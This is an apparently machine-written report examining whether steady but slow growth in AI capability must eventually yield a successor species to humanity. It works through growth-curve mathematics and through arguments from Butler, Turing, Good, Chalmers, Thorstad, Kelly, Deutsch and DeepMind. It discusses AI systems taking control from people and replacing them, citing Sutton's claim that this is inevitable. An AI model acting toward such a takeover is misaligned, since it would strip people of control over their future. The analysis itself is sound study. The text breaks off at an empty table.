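# Whether slow, unbounded growth in AI capability would inevitably produce a successor species to humanity

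## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Most disputes about its long-term future are about how soon machines will match people and how abruptly they would then pull ahead. One argument, however, is that machines will eventually surpass and replace humanity no matter how slowly they improve, as long as they keep improving. The American author Sam Harris popularized this argument in a 2016 talk, but the idea is more than 150 years old.

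Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Capability has a scale, on which AI systems and people can both have a place.
2. The capability of AI keeps rising.
3. The human threshold is a finite point on that scale.
4. So AI one day passes the human threshold.
5. A population of AI systems far enough past the threshold succeeds humanity.

Capability, written A, or A(t) for its level at time t, means how well an AI system performs across the tasks by which people understand and control the world. This measure is close to the one in Richard Ngo's "second species" argument, which the research group AI Impacts quotes. So many tasks may not fit on one scale. The philosopher David Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he is skeptical of the claim that machine intelligence has grown thirty-three-million-fold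 in fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for that to be both true and important. The argument from slow growth needs a less demanding scale, because "AI has passed people" makes sense as long as levels of capability can be ranked from lower to higher.

The human threshold is the level of capability at which AI matches people at what keeps them in control. That level depends on which people are meant. It is low if AI only has to match one person without tools. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets it much higher in *Close the Gates* (2024), where he describes systems that outdo entire institutions, such as one better at theoretical physics than the whole community of theoretical physicists. People also get better tools over time, including AI, so the threshold may rise. The argument then works only if the threshold stays below some finite level, or at least rises more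 slowly than AI capability does.

Nearly all of the dispute is about two steps in the argument. The first is that if capability keeps rising, it will eventually pass the threshold. This follows mathematically for some kinds of growth but not for others, because a quantity can rise every year forever and still stay below a fixed level. The second is that once AI passes the threshold, it will succeed humanity. This is a claim about power, so a growth curve can't settle it. It depends on who runs the machines, whether the machines can keep themselves going, and what people do in the meantime.

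Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by trial, error and reward), took both steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He called succession inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four. None of them depends on a particular date or rate of progress. The argument is mostly assertion, however. Sutton gave no growth curve to support his confidence that research will reach superintelligence, and he supported the step from greater intelligence to greater power only by stating the fourth reason.

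### Kinds of growth

On a hypothetical capability scale, people score 100 and today's AI scores 50. These numbers are made up, and only the shapes of the curves matter.

Persistent growth means that AI capability, A, is higher at every later time, though the gains may shrink. Suppose A starts at 50, gains 20 points in the first year, and then gains half as much each year as it did the year before. It rises to 70, then 80, 85 and 87.5, and keeps rising without ever reaching 90. If human capability stays at 90 or above, AI improves every year but never catches up with people.

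The same figures illustrate saturation, which is growth that levels off towards a ceiling it never passes. Saturation alone does not keep people ahead, because the ceiling may lie above human level. If the gains start at 35 points instead of 20, the ceiling rises to 120, and AI passes 100 in the second year and stays a little ahead forever. The numbered steps leave open whether a little ahead is "far enough past" people to succeed them.

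Unbounded growth eventually exceeds every fixed level, however slow it is. If AI capability starts at 50 points and gains one point a year, it reaches 100 after 50 years and 1,000 after 950. Capability that merely keeps rising is not certain to pass every level, because its yearly gains can shrink so quickly that it always stays below some limit.

Growth can keep slowing down and still be unbounded. Growth is sublinear when its yearly gain shrinks, as with a square root or a logarithm. Suppose AI's capability score is ten times the square root of the years elapsed. It starts at zero and reaches 10 after one year, 20 after four, 50 after twenty-five and 100 after a hundred. Logarithmic growth is far slower. If the score starts at zero in year 1 and gains ten points each time the year number doubles, it reaches 10 in year 2, 20 in year 4, 30 in year 8 and 100 only in year 1,024.

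Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage in each period, so the gains grow along with the total. It can be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while with a doubling every two years it would take twenty. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms (points per year) but is constant in relative terms (percent per year), since a rise from 1 to 2 and a rise from 2 to 4 are both doublings.

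A logistic curve, or sigmoid, is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens at a ceiling. For example, one that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 90 could have these yearly values, rounded to the nearest point: 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 38, 53, 67, 77, 83. For the first few years, it would be very hard to tell this curve from annual doubling.

Hyperbolic growth is so fast that its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after a year, 4 after another six months and 8 after another three, and the formula has no finite value at the end of the second year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a model of this kind in 2014. According to Thorstad, the first doubling in that model takes seven and a half months. The machine is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start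 just before eighteen months, and the curve goes to infinity at eighteen months.

No real population or machine can reach infinity, so a hyperbolic trend must eventually end. Thorstad's example is the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population by 2026. In the 2019 projection that Thorstad cites, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

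### What succession could mean

People who say that AI will succeed humanity may mean that AI will be more capable than people, that it will direct events instead of people, or that people will die out. It is easy to shift between these meanings without noticing. In Thorstad's summary, Bostrom fears that machines could render humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant", which are very different fates.

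Each can happen without the others. Chess programs have outplayed every human champion for many years, but they don't direct anything. Loss of control need not be fatal. Aguirre thinks that people would almost certainly lose control of highly superhuman AI, and that things might then go well for humanity or very badly, but the choice would no longer be ours. A pandemic could cause extinction without a successor if it killed everyone and the machines left behind stopped within weeks for lack of electricity and spare parts.

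In this report, a successor species is a population of AI systems that maintains and reproduces itself without people and directs the future in their place. "Species" is a figure of speech here, and humans may well survive such a succession.

Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Sutton's succession covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, and he told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring or as something alien. Others expect people to become the machines. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, roughly, that they were the last generation who would need to consider having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. If that ever worked, it would be hard to say who had succeeded whom. The argument from slow growth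 concerns the simpler case, in which the machines are distinct from humans.

### From Butler to Moravec

The English writer Samuel Butler made the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name "Cellarius" in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines* traces a line of descent from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, and contrasts this rapid development with the slow progress of animals and plants. Butler argued that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things, and that people are therefore breeding their own successors. He gave no date, writing only that people would find themselves the inferior race "in the course of ages" and that the upshot was "simply a question of time".

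In Butler's account, people survive but become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and he supposed that they would probably be better off. The machines still depend on people for feeding, repair and above all reproduction, and he wrote that they would be as badly off or worse if mankind disappeared. The machines are therefore masters but not yet a successor species, although Butler allowed that they might eventually acquire reproductive organs, since people have an interest in providing them. He wanted every machine destroyed at once, and argued that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

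It is hard to judge how seriously Butler meant the letter. He extrapolates from a long upward trend without explaining why it should have no ceiling. A note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays* connects the letter with the origin of *Erewhon*, Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, knew the novel.

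Turing took up the theme on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He thought they would outstrip people soon after machine thinking had started, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists the passage as a potentially rapid transition. His conclusion that machines would take control "at some stage" does not depend on that speed, however. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on the history of such fears, quotes him calling the prospect remote but "not astronomically remote", and almost certain to arrive within the next millennium if it arrived at all.

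The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would.

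Good was not predicting succession, although writers on machine takeover often cite him. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...". Many quotations leave out this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good's argument therefore concludes that machines would outclass people, but whether they would also replace people depends on their docility.

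In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that machines would succeed humanity in the full sense, and he foresaw a "postbiological" world. Sooner or later, he wrote, machines will know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", and culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next with no need of human biology. This removes the dependence on humans that held Butler's machines back. Moravec was no gradualist, and he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by about 2028. But his test for the takeover is whether machines can do without us, however long they take to reach that point.

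### Growth without an explosion

Good's intelligence explosion needs a feedback loop. A machine has to become good at designing machines, the machines it designs have to be better designers still, and the gains must not shrink so fast that the process stops. Aguirre also relies on a loop, in which each generation of AI brings in abilities, money and talent for building the next, and he sees no significant damping. The slow version of the argument doesn't need a loop. As long as growth is unbounded, AI would pass the human threshold even if human engineers did all the designing, each system was barely better than the last, and the improvements shrank every year.

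The best-known criticism of the intelligence explosion therefore applies only slightly to the slow argument. Thorstad attacks the assumption of sustained accelerating growth, which excludes linear and logarithmic curves on either measure of growth. He also points out that some of his opponents expect AI to reach two or three orders of magnitude beyond the human level, and that the philosopher David Chalmers expects it to go as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may come meaningfully close to human intelligence. Someone could accept his case against acceleration and still believe that machines will surpass people in a few centuries through small gains.

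In writing on AI, a "slow" or "continuous" takeoff often means something very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who uses "continuous progress" to mean that AI is one more, faster step in the hyperbolic growth of the world economy. The argument from slow growth does not require AI progress to follow this pattern.

Slow growth in capability also doesn't guarantee that its effects arrive slowly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with nuclear fission. The reaction in a pile of uranium peters out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. An engineer could raise that number gradually and still get an abrupt change at one.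 The comparison shows that a smooth rise can have a sharp consequence, but it gives no reason to think that AI has such a threshold. Fission past the critical point also involves the kind of feedback that the argument from slow growth doesn't assume.

The slow argument doesn't need the short period of very unusual growth that Good's explosion does, but its growth has to last much longer. The logarithmic curve that reaches the human level in year 1,024 requires a thousand years in which the factories keep running, somebody keeps paying for research and no generation decides to stop. Thorstad objects that projecting the current rate indefinitely into the future can't establish that growth will be sustained. He is discussing exponential and hyperbolic curves, but a projection over ten centuries has the same problem.

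## Philosophical arguments about a ceiling at the human level

If AI capability had a ceiling at or below the human level, even a thousand years of steady improvement would not take AI past people. Nobody has proved that no such ceiling exists, and the arguments are about how plausible one is. Most come from debates about an intelligence explosion, so only some of their steps matter for slow growth.

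Harris (2016), in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us*, argues from three premises: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines unless a catastrophe stops them, and that humans are not at the peak of intelligence, or probably anywhere near it. He concludes that someone will eventually build a superintelligent machine, and he calls it "a total non sequitur" to reply that this is 50 or 100 years away.

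The first premise is about whether machines can be intelligent at all. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, supports it by pointing to the brain, about 1,200 cubic centimetres of "salty porridge" that acquired general intelligence. This is good evidence that matter can reach the human level, but it isn't evidence about higher levels. The second premise is only that growth will persist, and growth can approach a ceiling forever without passing it. So only the third premise can rule out a low ceiling. Harris calls it "the crucial insight", but in the published version of his talk he gives little reason to believe it beyond saying that it seems overwhelmingly likely. When he dismisses the question of dates, he leaves out the third premise and argues from the first two alone, which aren't enough.

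Harris also has an argument that would work even if no mind could be cleverer than a person. Suppose a machine is only as smart as a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so in a week the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level work. The figure is shaky because it compares components, and a machine with faster components thinks faster only if it doesn't need far more steps for each thought. But the argument doesn't depend on a factor of a million, since even at a hundred times human speed the machine would do about two years of work every week.

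### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into steps so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which step fails. He distinguishes human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI within centuries, it will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.

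Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem with the evolutionary argument in a commentary on the paper. Perhaps intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, on very few planets. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on one of those planets, so its evolution here may tell us little about the difficulty. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentaries, Chalmers therefore relies mainly on brain emulation, which copies a result that evolution has already reached.

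The second premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than people. Chalmers argues that the first human-level AI will probably come from an extendible method, meaning one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. In his example, better sex doesn't lead to cleverer babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation probably isn't, because a more faithful copy of a brain is still only as clever as the brain. This is awkward for Chalmers, since his best argument that AI will reach the human level relies on emulation. He answers that emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or by making it easier to experiment on how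 thinking works.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, producing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. One likely reason is that pupils' brains limit what even the best teacher can achieve. The cases differ because machine designers can change the machine itself, but the parody shows that a method can keep improving for a while and still have a low ceiling.

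Chalmers lists the ways the second premise could be false. People might already be as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. Or minds above the human level might be possible but beyond our ability to build. He finds none of these very plausible, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit. This argument gives Harris's third premise the support it lacks. Natural selection favoured brains that helped people survive and reproduce on limited food, and there is no obvious reason why the best brain for that would also be the most intelligent one possible. The argument suggests that a limit at the human level would be surprising, but it doesn't rule one out or show how far above us a higher limit would be.

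The third premise is a more exact form of Good's feedback loop. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If each system can create a successor that is better by at least δ, then repeating the step often enough leads to AI++. The premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers replied, correctly, that his definition of δ excludes such a series, but this does not establish whether real machines would keep producing successors that meet the definition.

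The slow argument needs the first two premises but not their deadlines. Human-level AI could take fifty years or five thousand, and AI+ need not follow soon afterwards. The method also doesn't have to be extendible forever, because a small, finite extension is enough to get from human level to AI+, as Chalmers points out in his reply to McDermott.

Whether the slow argument needs anything like the third premise depends on where the human threshold is. AI+ only has to surpass the most intelligent individual, which is a much lower standard than surpassing people together with their tools and institutions. Growth beyond AI+ may therefore be necessary, but it doesn't have to come from machines that design machines.

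Chalmers allows for "defeaters", which he defines as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might lose interest in building AI or prevent others from building it, and AI+ systems might decline to build successors. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. Slow growth gives all defeaters more time to occur.

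### Does Thorstad's objection reach the slow argument?

Thorstad attacks the proportionality thesis. He points out that Chalmers supports it with a single observation, that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. The first is that it comes from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, and a high rate of return at one point doesn't show that the rate will stay high. The second is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could avoid the second objection by talking only about design ability.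 But then the example would have to show that a small difference in design ability between people led to a large difference in design ability between their machines. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

These are good objections to the evidence for an explosion, and a single anecdote is too little to support a law about all future machines. But they do much less to weaken the claim that AI will eventually pass people. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If people score 100 and the first machine to pass them scores 110, its successors score 115.5, then about 118, and the series levels off at about 121. Proportionality fails and there is no explosion, but every machine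 in the series is above the human level.

The objection does matter if 121 is not far enough past people for AI to succeed them. The slow argument then requires growth to continue for longer, and it can't rely on the proportionality thesis for that growth. Thorstad's other reasons for expecting growth to slow, such as the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, also apply to human researchers, so they could affect progress below the human level too.

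### DeepMind's "no human ceiling" assumption

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, plans on the assumption that AI will not stop advancing at a task once it matches the most capable human at that task. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out this assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their safety plan therefore doesn't rely purely on human supervisors, who may not be able to judge the work of a system better than they are. They give three reasons for the assumption.

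The first is that AI is already superhuman at several tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2024 the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643, compared with the highest human rating of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a game, and this difference gives the program an expected score of 98.8 percent against Carlsen at his peak. Shah and colleagues also cite Go, shogi (Japanese chess), the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins more accurately than the best scientists.

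These cases show that the best human performance isn't a general limit on machines. Chess is an especially good example, because people had studied it for centuries and were still far from the best possible play. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practice by playing itself any number of times. Governing a country and running a supply chain are closer to the abilities that keep people in control, and they offer much less practice and make it much harder to tell what went wrong.

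Second, Shah and colleagues expect superhuman performance to spread to more tasks because AI systems are becoming more general. Deep Blue could only play chess. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems, scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, and beat people with PhDs on a set of graduate-level science questions. This trend makes superhuman ability less likely to stay confined to games, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling further along.

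Third, Shah and colleagues looked for a principled argument that AI would stop at the human level and didn't find one, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They add that many superhuman systems use very different methods from people, so the limits of human thinking may not apply to them.

Learning from people does not by itself limit an AI system to their level, at least when the system can also learn from its own results. The history of Go, which Shah and colleagues also describe, supports this. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and became superhuman, and a later version did so purely by playing against itself. This counts against one possible argument for a ceiling at the human level, that a system trained on human work can only imitate it.

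Together, the three supports make a ceiling exactly at the human level look unlikely, but they don't show that growth is unbounded. Shah and colleagues don't claim that they do. They treat capabilities beyond the human level as "a serious possibility to prepare for", which is a sensible basis for a safety plan but a much weaker claim than inevitability.

### Kelly: many dimensions, all of them finite

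Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, argues in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has no single scale. He says people imagine it as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI on its way up. On that view, AI will end up above us, and it doesn't matter when. Kelly replies that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. He adds that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

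The usual reply is that one thing can be better than another in every dimension. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), uses the example of playing center field in baseball. This takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major league center fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, so it is easy to say who is the better player. A reader commented that we know which skills make up center fielding but understand intelligence much less well. That is a reasonable worry about measurement, but it doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless.

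AI may not have to be better than humans in every dimension. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* calls that a "rather strong assumption" that isn't needed to refute Kelly, and compares humans with chimpanzees instead. If Anyone Builds It's *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* makes a similar comparison. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and humans control the fate of the planet. The same point applies to Kelly's squirrel, which remembers acorns better than any person but lives in a forest that people can decide to keep or remove. Being better in one dimension offers little protection against something that is better in the dimensions that matter for control.

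Chalmers anticipated part of this objection in 2010 by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument uses one capacity, G, that grows, and another, H, that we care about. They can rise at different rates, as long as for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system (or every system of some particular kind) has at least that much H. In his version, G might be programming ability, which grows because better programmers can create better programmers. In the slow version, G could be any ability that engineers keep improving, and H could be any of the abilities that keep people in control. Chalmers admits that how closely different abilities are correlated is an open question. If one essential ability never rises far enough with the others, AI could improve forever without surpassing people at it.

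Kelly argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. He grants that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, but he expects that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares them to physical machines, which as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. But a successor species is a population, and its members could specialise. A thousand different systems could outperform people at a thousand different jobs even if none of them could do every job, so Kelly's argument counts against a single supermind but not against a society of specialists.

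He also objects that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, arguing that temperature, speed and space are finite and that reason probably is too. (The example of space is doubtful, as cosmologists don't know whether the universe is finite.) Even if he is right, the limit could be far above the human level.

The limit would block the threshold only if it were at or very near the human level. Kelly raises this possibility when he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" The question is fair, because Harris gives little support for his view that we aren't. But Kelly already answers it for some dimensions when he calls a calculator a genius in maths and says that Google's memory is beyond ours. If people are far from the maximum in arithmetic and memory, it would be odd if they had reached it in everything else, and Kelly offers no evidence that they have.

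### Vinding: individual minds and the tools around them

Kelly also says that intelligence is only one factor in progress, because no amount of thinking about cells will cure cancer without experiments. The writer Magnus Vinding similarly distinguishes between two meanings of "intelligence", the cognitive ability of an individual and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving goals such as putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the moon takes many people and a lot of equipment.

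Vinding then compares two models of history. In the first, individual human brainpower is the main limit on technology, so progress explodes once machines have more brainpower than humans. In the second, human thinking is one bottleneck among many, alongside mining, manufacturing, energy and scientific instruments. He prefers the second. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, and some groups of people at that time may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Almost all the change since then has been in culture and tools. On this model, technology would continue to grow at about the same pace as in recent decades even if AI matched 80, 90 or even 100 percent of human cognitive abilities.

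This is a strong argument against using an individual brain as the standard. A machine cleverer than any single person may be no match for eight billion people with factories, libraries and power stations. Including all these people and their tools raises the human threshold a long way, perhaps by centuries of slow growth, but the threshold is still finite. AI systems can also read the libraries and operate the factories, and the more of the work machines do, the less the tools add to people's advantage.

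Vinding's preferred model resembles a slow succession. In his account, tools played a meaningful part in the little progress made in 20,000 BC, contributed a large share of progress by 1500, and contributed still larger shares by 1950 and 2020, so the human share has kept falling. But a falling share need not reach zero, and even a small share can be essential. Vinding stresses that people and machines are both necessary in today's network. If some human contribution remained necessary forever, AI would never become a successor species, but Vinding's model doesn't show that any human contribution will remain necessary.

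### Deutsch: people as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. If he is right, an AI couldn't have ideas that were permanently beyond human understanding. It could still think faster than a person or hold more in memory, but people could use technology to increase their own speed and memory.

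The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument that AI++ is impossible because ordinary computers can never create anything in a higher class of computing power. Chalmers replied that intelligence isn't the same as computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class despite enormous differences in intelligence. Deutsch can accept the gap in intelligence between animals and people, since he doesn't think animals are universal explainers. But ordinary people and Einstein are both universal explainers on his view, and the difference between them still matters a great deal to physics.

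Speed and numbers could matter even more. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest that AI with only today's human abilities could achieve qualitatively more than people do if it ran at a much larger scale and speed. A person who needed ten years of study to understand the plans of Chalmers's being would be universal in Deutsch's sense but would still lose to it.

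Universality rules out minds we could never understand, but the human threshold is about performance, which includes finishing in time. Deutsch's best reply is that people could speed themselves up too, in which case the outcome would depend on whether people or machines improved faster.

Another of Deutsch's claims is a bigger problem for the slow argument. He thinks that creating explanations is a distinct ability, that programs without it don't acquire it by getting better at other things, and that researchers will need a new philosophical understanding of how it works before they can build it. If so, AI could improve for centuries at everything else and never become a universal explainer. Chalmers's reply to another critic, Igor Aleksander, applies here. Aleksander had said that designing a superhuman system requires complete self-knowledge, and Chalmers answered that engineers could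 copy a brain without much theory, or let machine learning or artificial evolution find a design. Evolution also produced explainers without understanding anything, so there is good reason to doubt that the philosophy has to come first. But this doesn't show that small improvements to existing programs will add up to the missing ability, and if they won't, progress on other abilities can't be used to predict when anyone will find it.

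## What the mathematics of growth guarantees

Even if there is no ceiling exactly at the human level, AI that improves slowly may never surpass people. Whether it does depends partly on the shape of its growth, and for an idealized curve, that part of the question has an exact mathematical answer.

A quantity that rises forever either passes every level or closes in on a limit. The proof takes five steps:

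1. Suppose AI capability, A, never stops rising but doesn't pass every level. Then there is at least one level that it never passes.
2. If A never passes 95, it never passes 96 or 200 either. Among all the levels that A never passes, there is a lowest one, L. (This is a basic property of the real numbers, which have no gaps.)
3. Choose a small margin, such as 0.01. Because L is the lowest level that A never passes, A must pass L − 0.01 at some date.
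4. A never falls, so from that date on it stays between L − 0.01 and L.
5. The same reasoning works for a margin of 0.0001, or any other. So A gets as close to L as anyone cares to specify, and stays that close.

If the human threshold is 100, A eventually passes it when L is 120 but never does when L is 90 or exactly 100. Persistent growth alone therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will surpass people.

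Unbounded growth can, but it is more than the argument needs, because any ceiling above the threshold is enough to get AI past people.

### Four curves and one threshold

Suppose that AI capability starts at 10 and the human threshold stays at 100. Here are four ways in which capability could rise every year, where t is the number of years elapsed and ln is the natural logarithm:

| Capability | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 | Passes 100 |
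|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + t | 20 | 60 | 110 | 1,010 | after 90 years |
| 10 + √t | 13.2 | 17.1 | 20 | 41.6 | after 8,100 years |
| 10 + ln(1 + t) | 12.4 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 16.9 | after about 10^39 years |
| 10 + 80(1 − e^(−t/50)) | 24.5 | 60.6 | 79.2 | just under 90 | never |

Each curve has to gain 90 points. The straight line gains one a year, so it takes 90 years. The square root of t takes 90 × 90, or 8,100, years. The logarithm reaches 90 when 1 + t equals e^90, which takes about 1.2 × 10^39 years. In the last curve, the term e^(−t/50) shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the total gain stays below 80 points and capability never reaches 90.

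The curve that never reaches the threshold is the highest of the four at every yearly reading for the first 51 years. Someone comparing them in year 50 would probably pick it as one of the two most likely to overtake people and rule out the square root, which does eventually overtake them.

The logarithmic curve is mathematically certain to pass 100, so an AI that followed it would "inevitably" surpass human capability, but far too late to matter to humanity. If the curve had started at the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, it would now be at 33. Harris may be right to dismiss a delay of 50 or 100 years, but he can't dismiss every finite delay, because something may halt progress first.

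Logarithmic growth can still be fast enough to matter. If the formula is 10 + 20 ln(1 + t), capability reaches 100 after 89 years, a year sooner than on the straight line. The threshold matters just as much. On the original logarithmic curve, each further point multiplies the total wait by about 2.7, so it takes 147 years to reach 15 and about 22,000 to reach 20. If we know only that AI progress is logarithmic, then, we know almost nothing about whether AI will overtake people in a century or long after the stars have gone out.

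An event can be certain and still have an infinite average waiting time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove this for a model in which AI systems do the research and improvements arrive at random times. If greater capability speeds up further improvement even slightly, capability in the model is certain to reach infinity at some finite date. But if the strength of that effect is unknown and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of still waiting after t years shrinks only in proportion to 1/t when t is large, which is slow enough to make the average wait infinite.

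### Speed at each level of capability

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper that the research organisation Forethought published in August, describes growth by its speed:

dA/dt = f(A)

The left side is the rate at which capability rises, and f gives this rate for each level of capability. If f(A) is always 1, capability rises by one point a year, whatever its level. If f(A) = 0.02A, it rises by 2 percent a year.

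Ord's "positivity condition" is that f(A) is greater than zero at every level from the starting point upwards. To find how long AI takes to reach some level A′ from its starting level A₀, he adds up the time that each small gain takes:

t(A′) = ∫ (1/f(A)) dA, from A₀ to A′

This is like estimating the time for a car journey by dividing the length of each stretch of road by its speed limit and adding up the results. Here f corresponds to the speed, so where f is small, 1/f is large and the stretch takes a long time.

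The positivity condition is stronger than persistent growth, because it requires that capability would be rising at every *level*, not just that it is rising at every *time*. The fourth curve in the table shows the difference. Its speed is (90 − A)/50, which is 1.6 points a year at the start, 0.2 at level 80 and zero at level 90. Capability never reaches 90, so it never stops rising, but the positivity condition fails. By Ord's integral, AI on this curve takes 219 years to reach 89, 334 to reach 89.9 and 449 to reach 89.99. Closing nine-tenths of the remaining gap always takes another 115 years, so the time to reach 90 is infinite.

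If f is continuous and positive at every level, capability eventually passes every level. Ord needs the condition to hold all the way up because he is interested in whether capability could reach infinity. For AI to pass people, the condition only has to hold from the starting level up to and including the threshold. If improvement never falls below a thousandth of a point per year on that stretch, AI will cover the 90 points in at most 90,000 years, whatever happens higher up. But if f falls to zero at level 60, AI stalls there, even if progress above 60 would have been easy.

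An appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the growth that different rules produce. The table below shows seven of these rules and adds the number of years each takes to go from 10 to 100, with any constants set to 1.

| Speed f(A) | Growth in the long run | Years from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
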